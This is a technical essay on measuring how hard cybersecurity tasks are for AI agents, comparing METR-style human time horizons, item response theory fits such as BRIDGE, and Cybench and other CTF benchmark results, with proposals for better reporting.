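*BRIDGE*, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, fits such a line. It uses the successes and failures of more than 150 models and agents on five benchmarks. One benchmark is METR's set of 170 tasks, mostly software work, which supplies the human times. The others are SWE-bench Verified (500 repairs to open-source software), machine-learning competitions, office work from 44 occupations, and *Cybench*. Only 51% of the combinations of agent and task have a result, but IRT can handle missing results. Where METR ran a model several times on a task, *BRIDGE* combines the runs into one result, which is a success if at least half of them succeeded.

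They then fitted the two-parameter model to all the results together, without human times, and afterwards compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the logarithm of human time. A straight line fitted with an R² of 0.81, a correlation of 0.9. METR's tasks range from single-step computer actions to AI research, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

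Each unit of difficulty on the line multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a residual can be converted into minutes. If a task that takes people 30 minutes is two units harder for agents than the line predicts, it is about as hard for them as a typical 153-minute task (30 × 2.26²). If it is two units easier, it is about as hard as a typical 6-minute task (30 / 2.26²). At the average discrimination across all the benchmarks, 2.17, an agent with a 50% chance on a typical 30-minute task would succeed on the harder task about 1% of the time and on the easier one about 99% of the time.

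Such calculations depend on which variable the line was fitted to predict. *BRIDGE* fitted its line to predict time from difficulty, and on that line a doubling of human time corresponds to 0.85 units of difficulty. To predict difficulty from time, an evaluator should fit a separate line for that purpose, on which a doubling corresponds to about 0.69 units. The two lines agree for tasks of average length but give different residuals for very short and very long ones.

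METR's tasks had an average discrimination of 3.92, which the line converts to a slope of about 3.3 per doubling of human time. METR's success curves have a slope of only about 0.6. Part of the difference arises because reducing repeated runs to one result removes mixed outcomes. But a difference is also what one would expect if agents' success depends steeply on a task's difficulty and human time measures that difficulty imprecisely. Giving each task its own difficulty keeps the residuals from flattening the curve.

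### Thirteen Cybench tasks

*BRIDGE* tested the line on security tasks by using it to predict human times for *Cybench* and comparing the predictions with the first solve times. The comparison covered only 13 of the 40 tasks. Twelve of the 13 predictions (92.3%) were within a factor of two of the first solve time, and the R² was 0.45. If only 70% of such predictions were within a factor of two in the long run, a sample of 13 would still do this well about one time in 16.

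The researchers excluded every task that no model solved because those tasks have no reliable difficulty value. This is reasonable, but it removes the tasks most likely to be much harder for agents than for people. A task that the winning team solved in five minutes and every agent failed would be the worst possible case for the method, but the comparison excludes it.

The R² of 0.45 also measures something different from the 0.81. Two of the methods that *BRIDGE* compares itself with have negative values on *Cybench*, which a squared correlation can't have. The figure must measure how close the predictions come to the recorded times, so predictions that are in the right order but all too long would lower it. By that standard 0.45 is respectable, but it is low for a method that was within a factor of two on 12 of the 13 tasks. This suggests that the 13 times were close together or that the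 one miss was large. For example, suppose the 12 good predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4 and the bad one by a factor of four. If *BRIDGE* calculated R² on logarithms, the 13 times then had a standard deviation of only about a factor of two. Guessing the same middling time for every task would have been within a factor of two for roughly two-thirds of them.

*BRIDGE* did much better than the competing methods. A method that used raw success rates instead of IRT gave estimates that were too short, and only two of the 13 were within a factor of two. It failed because the models that attempted *Cybench* were newer than those that attempted METR's tasks, so the same success rate indicated a harder task on *Cybench*. IRT is designed to correct for this difference between the models.

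Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated times for the 13 tasks from their descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro came within a factor of two on five tasks and GPT-5.2 on one, and *BRIDGE* reports that both consistently guessed too long. But the models were told to imagine an experienced competitor working alone, and their estimates were then compared with the fastest team's time in a contest. Some of the estimates judged too long may have been accurate for a person working alone.

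The same problem affects the interpretation of *BRIDGE*'s success. Its line comes from METR's times for paid individuals, but its predictions match first solve times, which are usually shorter than an ordinary professional would need. If an ordinary professional would take four times as long as the winning team, the predictions are only about a quarter of the time a professional needs. The 13 tasks would then be about 1.7 units easier for agents than METR tasks of the same professional length. As in the two-group model, we can't distinguish a bias in the human times from a general advantage for agents on security tasks.

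The data linking the two benchmarks is also limited. Of the nine models with results on *Cybench*, only GPT-4o, from May 2024, also had results on METR's tasks. The other links are indirect, through other benchmarks, mainly SWE-bench Verified, which shares six models with METR's tasks and seven with *Cybench*. If software repair is unusually easy for the newer models compared with the rest of their abilities, it will distort the predicted times for security tasks.

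*BRIDGE*'s time predictions show some signs of error on SWE-bench Verified, where human annotators sorted the tasks into four time ranges. *BRIDGE* predicted the right range for 41.6% of the tasks. Putting every task in the most common range, 15 minutes to an hour, would have been right for 52%. The predictions carried some information about the order, since the median prediction was longer for tasks in longer ranges. But *BRIDGE* correctly placed only 18% of the tasks that belonged in the most common range, and it predicted that most tasks in the benchmark would be short. Agents may find these repairs easier than METR tasks of the same length, or the annotators may have overestimated the times.

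Finally, the *Cybench* difficulties depend on the set-up used to measure them. The researchers allowed at most 15 steps per attempt, and they note that some models may have refused. Their nine models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, yet 27 of the 40 tasks went unsolved and were dropped. At around that time, however, Claude Opus 4.5 solved most of Anthropic's own subset of the benchmark. With more steps, many of the 27 would probably have had a usable difficulty, and the test would have been much more informative.

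### Few agents, many of them related

Estimating a single task's difficulty takes more agents than most security studies have. Suppose half the people and half the agents solve a task. To detect a one-unit difference in difficulty between the groups at two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 32 independent people and 32 independent agents, even if everyone's ability is already known. If only 10% of each group solve it, the evaluator needs about 89 of each.

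*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* has only 12 agent set-ups, so the differences it shows between human and agent difficulty are very uncertain. For example, nine set-ups solved one cryptography task and 11 solved a logic task, while human teams did slightly better on the cryptography task. Relative to human teams, agents did better on the logic task than on the cryptography task by 1.6 log-odds units, but the standard error is about 1.3 if the set-ups are independent, so chance could easily produce this gap.

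The set-ups aren't independent, either. They combine four scaffolds with three Claude models, so if one set-up can use a technique, several others probably can too. If the unexplained part of their results on a task has a correlation of 0.3 between set-ups, 12 set-ups provide about as much information as three independent ones. *BRIDGE* has far more agents, but at least nine of its entries are scaffolds, or versions of scaffolds, around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A standard fit treats each of them as an independent test-taker, so it underestimates the uncertainty.

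Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, offer a partial remedy, which they tested on coding tasks. They split an agent's ability into a value for the model and a value for the scaffold:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b(task)

Agents that share a model then share part of their ability. This also helps to link benchmarks, since the same model appears on different leaderboards much more often than the same combination of model and scaffold. However, a scaffold adds the same amount on every task in this formula, which is doubtful for security tasks. A browser tool, for example, should help greatly on web tasks and hardly at all on a cipher. In the 17-task study, the two scaffolds with poor support for web sessions failed in all 12 of their pairings of model and web task, while the other two succeeded in five of 12.

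Results alone can't give a finite difficulty for a task that every agent passes or every agent fails. If every agent fails, the results show only that the difficulty is somewhere above the agents' abilities, and the likelihood keeps rising as the estimate goes to infinity. Some fitting methods avoid this by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, but that assumption then largely determines the estimate. Twenty of the tasks in *CWE-bench* have this problem. New models eventually solve the unsolved tasks, which makes their difficulty measurable, but they also start to solve the easy tasks every time, so the set of tasks with a measurable difficulty changes as agents improve.

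### Difficulties that depend on the pool

If the Rasch model were exactly true, a task's difficulty would be the same whichever agents an evaluator used to estimate it, and agents of similar ability would differ on a task only by luck. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found larger differences than luck would suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar overall success rates, 67% and 64%, but Opus solved 33 tasks at least once that Astra failed in all four attempts, and Astra solved 17 that Opus always failed. That makes 50 such tasks in total. Luck alone would produce about 16 if the agents' chances of success on the contested tasks were spread evenly between zero and one, and a different distribution would change that estimate. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold, and refusals counted as failures, so some of the excess may not reflect differences in skill.

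The AI difficulty of a task is therefore an average over the agents in the pool. In the 17-task study, replacing the scaffolds that handle web tasks poorly with better ones would turn two very hard web tasks into medium ones, without any change to the tasks. Ability estimates shift in the same way. *BRIDGE* ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while a similar statistical model from the research organisation Epoch AI ranks Gemini 3 Pro first. *BRIDGE* attributes such disagreements to the choice of benchmarks, and its own estimate for Opus 4.5 is based only on software repair.

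Evaluators who want to track a mismatch between human and agent difficulty over several years need to keep some tasks and some agents fixed. They can estimate difficulties once, from a stated pool of agents, and hold them constant as they add new models. They can then see when a task has become easier for new models than its original difficulty predicts. Re-estimating everything at each release would hide part of that change, because the difficulties would shift too.

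### Public results for a joint fit

No published study appears to fit people's and agents' results on the same security tasks in one item response model. The 17-task study comes closest in design because it gave human teams and agents identical tasks, but it compares only raw solve rates. Its human teams also had help from Claude, so its human difficulty values partly reflect how hard the tasks are for people using Claude. *AIRTBench* has more tasks, but its groups of people are unequal, and a proper fit would need the individual human records behind its totals.

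Task-level results for agents are easier to find. The results Zhang and colleagues collected for *Cybench* are public, in a complete table of eight models and 40 tasks. The table gives partial credit, the fraction of a task's guiding questions that a model answered, so many unsolved tasks have a score above zero. That would help to separate hard tasks from very hard ones, but the two models of difficulty above accept only successes and failures, and answering a guiding question differs from finding the flag unaided. The table also covers so few models that one result can greatly change a task's estimated difficulty. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have almost identical averages, 0.198 and 0.196, but on one web task GPT-4o scored full marks and Claude 3 Opus scored zero.

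AIMS Lab, a research group at Stanford, describes a larger table on its *NYU CTF Bench* page, with 15 leaderboard submissions scored right or wrong on 400 tasks. The lab is withholding its formatted copy because the original submissions have no stated redistribution terms. The data on human difficulty is weaker still, with first solve times for *Cybench* and AI-assisted estimates by Peters for 50 NYU CTF tasks.

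## Whether one scale in human minutes is enough

Without a joint fit for people and agents, evaluators usually grade security tasks by human time alone. When they report that an agent has a one-hour horizon, readers can apply that figure to new tasks only if five assumptions hold:

1. Human time means the same thing for every task.
2. Tasks that take people longer are harder for agents.
3. Equal ratios of human time are equal steps in AI difficulty, so that moving from 3 to 30 minutes is as big an advance as moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
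4. One ability number describes an agent.
5. Tasks longer than any in the test suite follow the same pattern.

All five are approximations, and some are good enough for one purpose but not for another.

### Whose minutes

How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the system. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on a few real requests for fixes and changes to METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. For an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the success curve predicts a 90% chance of success on that fix based on the maintainer's time and 44% based on the contractor's.

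The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Writing simple comments in ten files was one of the easiest jobs for a maintainer and took less than five minutes, but three models failed it in every one of about 30 attempts. METR's scale therefore measures the time a skilled newcomer would need. Some attackers, however, have studied a product for months. If the same ratios held in security, which is untested, a one-hour horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of such an attacker's time.

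Even within METR's suite, a minute does not always measure the same thing. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For the suite's shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR timed its own staff and started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

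### A curve from human time to AI difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian tested two of the assumptions using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Predictiveness is how well human time predicts AI difficulty. Comparability is whether multiplying human time by a given factor increases AI difficulty by the same amount anywhere on the scale. They assumed, without testing it, that human time has a consistent meaning.

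METR's success curve assumes that AI difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall. In their fuller model,

AI difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

Closely related tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, share a family effect, and each task also has its own task effect. These two effects make up the task's residual. The fitting procedure estimates the curve, the typical size of the residuals and the AIs' abilities jointly.

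The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Human time predicts very little within that range, but it still predicts AI difficulty well over the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian judge how well it predicts by comparison with a line on which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty.

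A flat stretch also makes horizons misleading, because an agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches the agent's ability. Suppose that each doubling of human time adds 0.2 units of difficulty on the flat stretch and 1 unit above it. An agent then needs to gain about 0.7 units of ability to move its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, and 3.3 units to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same on a chart of horizons. Small errors also matter more on the flat stretch. If an evaluator overestimates an agent's ability by 0.2 units, its horizon comes out 15% too long above 30 minutes but twice as long as it should be below. (The figures 0.2 and 1 are invented for illustration, but Nguyen and Fithian do conclude that the move from 3 to 30 minutes is much the easier of the two.)

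A flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to draw it better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested it on held-out tasks. They divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups at a time and scored the predictions on the fifth. Splitting a family across groups would make the test too easy, because a model fitted to one crossword task can predict results on another more accurately. They used four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, for a total of 12 comparisons. The flexible curve did better than the straight line in all 12, both in the fuller model and in a simpler one without residuals.

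Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the success curves from all the models are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore changes the estimated time horizons of earlier AIs more than those of the latest ones.

It is unclear why the curve is flat there. The time people spend on instructions could contribute if it varies from task to task, because that would add noise to short times and flatten the curve. A fixed overhead would instead squeeze the recorded times together and make the curve steeper. The suite's make-up could also contribute, since the tasks that take seconds come from a different collection from the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in AI success rates at the boundary, at about one minute, so the change of collection may explain some of the steepness just below the flat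 stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their own model, which have no units of time. After they rescaled and shifted the abilities to fit METR's scale, the two sets of numbers almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from their own model did. METR's horizons can therefore be a good measure of general ability on the suite even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. This supports using horizons to rank agents and track their progress, but not to predict how an agent would do on a ten-minute task.

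All these results come from a suite made up mainly of software tasks. METR lists cybersecurity as one of the suite's three main fields, along with software engineering and machine learning, but doesn't give the number of tasks in each. In the original 170-task version, the security tasks were among the 97 from HCAST, a collection that also covers machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Security tasks are therefore probably a minority, and a curve for them alone could differ from the curve for the whole suite.

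A similar flat stretch in security tasks would affect some of the figures that evaluators use. Lyptus estimates that nearly all of the beginners' tasks in InterCode-CTF take between 2 and 30 minutes, and AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% reliability falls in the same range. To check for a flat stretch, an evaluator would have to fit the same kind of curve to results from many agents on several hundred security tasks.

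### Weaker links outside software

In a July 2025 comparison, METR applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Success fell even more steeply with human time on competitive programming problems than in METR's own suite, but it hardly depended on video length for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below one half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, so the time horizon is a poor measure of the model's abilities here. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length.

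Measures that seem to reflect human effort can also fail to predict AI success. METR expected the price of a freelance programming job to be a good stand-in for the hours it takes, but found no significant relationship between price and the success of OpenAI's o1, and could not explain why. The points that organisers assign to CTF challenges are a similar stand-in, and need to be checked against AI success before anyone uses them to measure AI difficulty.

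METR also found that on two benchmarks the link between time and success weakened as models approached the top score. The best models did almost as well on the longest questions as on the shortest. AISI's narrow suite may have reached the same point with Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's comparison included no benchmark devoted to security. METR lists CVE-Bench among the benchmarks it would like to add once human times are available, and Lyptus has since estimated human times for it.

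*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest link between human time and AI success. The study tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based work from nearly all kinds of occupation. People with experience of each job rated the responses, and a response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. For each tenfold increase in human time, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27. This equals 0.08 per doubling, about a third of the lowest slope at which METR considers a time horizon meaningful. In computing and mathematical jobs, the group closest to security work, the slope was about 0.09. Half of the 22 job groups showed no clear relationship between human time and AI success.

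With such a flat curve, horizons grow very fast even when agents improve slowly, because the horizon doubles each time an agent's ability rises by the slope. On these tasks, horizons doubled every 2.7 months, but the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report changes in the success rate. Readers need the slope to interpret a doubling time for security tasks, since a shallow slope alone can make progress look rapid.

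In Mertens and colleagues' study, unlike in CTFs, the models had no tools and wrote a single response of at most 700 words, people judged its quality, and the human times were the workers' own reports. Errors in those times would flatten the curve, but to account for the whole difference from METR's results, the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, because METR's tasks have more definite right answers. CTFs also have more definite right answers, so human time probably predicts success on them better than on office work. It may predict success less well on security work without a definite answer, such as judging whether a network's design is safe.

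### Two agents that both score 50%

Suppose a suite has ten web tasks and ten reverse engineering tasks, and each takes a person one hour. A specialist agent solves all the web tasks and none of the reverse engineering tasks. A generalist agent solves each task in half of its attempts. Both agents score 50% and have a one-hour horizon.

They would be dangerous in different ways. Against a web target, an attacker would always succeed with the specialist but would have only a 50% chance per attempt with the generalist. Against a reverse engineering target, the specialist would never succeed, however many times the attacker ran it, while the generalist would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If an evaluator counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the generalist's score rises to about 97% and the specialist's stays at 50%.

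The specialist's horizon also depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. Assuming a slope of 0.6, adding ten more one-hour web tasks raises its score to 67% and its horizon to about 2 hours 14 minutes. Adding ten more reverse engineering tasks instead lowers its score to 33% and its horizon to 27 minutes. The generalist's horizon stays at one hour in both cases.

Real agents are somewhere between the two. As described earlier, GPT-5 always solved some tasks, never solved others and sometimes solved the rest, which partly fits both patterns. But repeated runs alone can't show whether an agent is a specialist, because an agent may fail one task every time and still solve others of the same kind. An evaluator also has to compare results across kinds of task.

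There is some evidence that one number is a fair summary. Across METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Part of that correlation arises because most models succeed at tasks that take humans a few seconds and fail at tasks that take them many hours. The correlation among tasks of similar length, which matters more here, must be lower, and AI companies' agents can differ a lot on such tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar overall scores on *CWE-bench* but solved noticeably different tasks.

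One number per agent also requires all agents to have the same slope. According to METR, an agent's 50% horizon and slope together determine its horizon at every other success rate. With h for the 50% horizon and b for the slope per doubling, the horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(0.69/b)

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6 would lengthen the 80% horizon from 12 to 27 minutes. METR has traditionally estimated a separate slope for each agent, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all agents predicted held-out results better on 11 of their 12 scores. A difference in slope between two agents is therefore often noise, and on this point the evidence supports the assumption that a single number can describe an agent's ability.

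A single scale in human minutes fails badly across widely different skills. METR estimated that in early 2025, horizons for visual computer use (working with programs through a screen and mouse) were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. An agent with a 100-minute horizon on code would have one of only 1 to 2.5 minutes on visual computer use. The estimate is rough because METR often had only an overall score for each agent and had to assume a slope of 0.6. The developers of one of the visual computer use benchmarks attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Most CTFs can be solved from a command line, so a horizon measured on CTFs doesn't reflect this weakness, even though some real attacks and much defensive work involve graphical programs.

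### Beyond the longest tested task

Task suites usually have the fewest tasks and the least reliable human times at the long end of the scale, so evaluators know least about the range that the newest agents have reached. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range over which the best models' horizons grew during 2025. The post concludes that nobody should draw large conclusions about AI timelines from so few tasks. METR has since added many long tasks, but it still calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

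Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line found so far must continue for longer tasks. The curve could flatten again at several days or weeks, and agents would then pass through that range quickly without a large gain in ability. It could also get steeper, in which case horizons would stall while agents kept improving. A straight-line model can't show either change because it has one slope for the whole scale.

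Longer tasks also tend to differ in kind from shorter ones. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, noted that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, while all the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. The agent might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works completely alone, and the suite has no tasks that could be used to tell which.

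Security tasks have the same problem at shorter lengths. A CTF that takes 12 hours may involve one very obscure weakness, while 12 hours of work on a real network may involve dozens of ordinary steps. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest self-contained tasks but completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Forecasts also extrapolate from past dates to future ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth to METR's data, and all four fitted equally well. The simplest shape gives a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for the date when horizons reach 125 years, while one with accelerating growth gives July 2028 to March 2032. A good fit to past results therefore doesn't settle which forecast is right.

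### Trends, single tasks and safe limits

The best argument for measuring difficulty in human minutes is that people understand them. Peters argues that the point of a time-horizon chart is to be easy to understand, and that it isn't meant to be a final judgment of risk. Human minutes also prompt questions that a benchmark score of 40% doesn't. A policymaker who hears that agents succeed half the time on attack tasks that take a person six minutes can ask when agents will manage tasks that take an hour or a day, and what defenders need to do before then.

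Human time also lets evaluators continue a series after agents can solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks. When that happens with *Cybench*, its percentage score stops being useful, and a percentage on a harder benchmark isn't comparable with it. Tasks from both benchmarks can be placed on one scale of human time, as long as evaluators measure that time in the same way. Peters in 2025 and Lyptus in 2026 measured it differently, so there is a break between their results.

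An error that changes all human times by the same factor also leaves trends unchanged, and forecasts based on them change little. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which would bring the horizon to one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if all the horizons were really half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long.

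AISI tracks the trend in its time horizons to help the UK government prepare, but says the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

But trends also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change like this doesn't undermine the claim that horizons double every few months, but it could make progress appear to have recently sped up by a fifth.

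Claims about a single task need much more than a horizon. For an agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, suppose that the AI difficulty of tasks with the same human time varies by a standard deviation of two doublings. This is an illustrative figure, not a measured one. If the residuals also follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of tasks lie within two doublings of the typical difficulty, which gives these chances of success:

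| Human solve time | Typical task | Middle two-thirds of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 50% to 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 8% to 50% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 3% to 23% |

For two in three one-hour tasks, the agent's chance of success is between 23% and 77%, and for the rest it falls outside that range. A 15-minute task at the difficult end of its range is as hard for the agent as a 4-hour task at the easy end of its range.

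The ranges are probably too narrow because they use the slope of 0.6, which the spread in AI difficulty has already flattened. If the spread is two doublings, the underlying slope must be about 0.85, and the range for one-hour tasks widens to 16–84%.

A horizon is least useful as a safe upper limit. The example agent has a one-hour horizon, but it still has a 14% chance of success on a typical task that takes experts eight hours. If an attacker can use the agent against 20 such targets and needs only one success, the chance of at least one is about 95%, assuming the outcomes are independent.

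An evaluator who wants a limit could estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds only 1% of the time. METR's formula gives about 200 hours for this agent, or about 14 hours if the slope is 1.2 instead of 0.6. Current suites can't be used to settle which figure is right, because the longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes 12 hours and the longest in METR's takes about 30. Even the 14-hour figure would not guarantee failure on longer tasks, since one with a large negative residual could be easy for the agent.

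Claims of very high reliability have similar problems. Kwa estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, even 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian's model includes those differences, yet its success curves for the strongest AIs nearly match those of the simpler model. The tenfold figure therefore seems to depend heavily on how the statistician models the differences.

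### Other ways to report results

An evaluator can fit a separate success curve for each kind of task. This would distinguish the specialist from the generalist and answer the question that a defender with a particular kind of system is likely to ask, but it requires many tasks. With ten web tasks whose human times are near an agent's horizon, each of which the agent always or never solves, and a slope of 0.6, the horizon for web tasks would be uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. Forty tasks would reduce that to a factor of about two. Evaluators with fewer tasks can use the slope fitted to the whole suite and estimate only the horizon for each kind. METR tried a similar shortcut on its own suite, using only overall scores and a fixed slope, and the results differed from its usual horizons by less than a factor of two.

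Fitting a separate curve to each category doesn't help if human time predicts AI difficulty poorly within a category, and CTF categories are broad. Two web tasks may pose very different problems for an agent if one needs a long interactive session and the other needs a single clever request.

Evaluators can also keep the single scale and publish the residuals beside it. Nguyen and Fithian propose two charts. One plots every task's AI difficulty against its human time, so readers can see how widely tasks of the same length vary and where the curve goes flat. The other shows how the chance of success at a few fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, has changed from one AI release to the next. In METR's data, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, so readers can see the flat stretch without knowing anything about curve fitting. Evaluators with a large suite and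 many agents already have the results needed for both charts. For AISI, the first chart would show whether its six longest tasks are typical for their length or unusually easy for agents. It would also help evaluators spot individual tasks that need a closer look, which a success rate for each category would not.

Ability scores without units of time avoid the conversion into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian suggest reporting them when it is unclear what human time measures, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does something similar across many benchmarks, including ones with no human times. The scores are no better than horizons at describing a specialist, because they also reduce each agent to one number. They are also hard to explain, because a policymaker can't tell from a one-unit gain what the agent can now do. Since the scores closely matched METR's horizons, an evaluator who switched to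 them would see almost the same trend but lose the familiar unit.

A more ambitious idea is to grade tasks by what they demand. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use 18 separate scales for demands such as reasoning, comprehension and knowledge, so an agent gets a profile of abilities. A language model rates each test question on every scale from written criteria, without seeing how AI models performed on it. Romero and colleagues then tie the levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

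level = −log_B(share who succeed)

B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten would succeed at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Almost no test has a sample that represents the whole world, so a language model also estimates the share of people worldwide who would succeed from the results of those who took the test.

A scale like this may suit security tasks. In *AIRTBench*, the share of people who failed a task predicted AI difficulty better than the time successful people took. Separate scales could also represent causes of failure that evaluators have already seen, such as having to keep track of an interactive session over many steps.

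But Romero and colleagues used school assessments and general reasoning tests, and left out questions that need pictures. Very few people can solve even an easy binary exploitation task, so any figure for the worldwide share who can would be a guess at a tiny number. A security version would need a narrower reference group, such as working professionals, and records of how many of them failed each task. It would also need written criteria for the demands that matter in security work, and a test of whether they predict agents' success on new tasks better than human time does.
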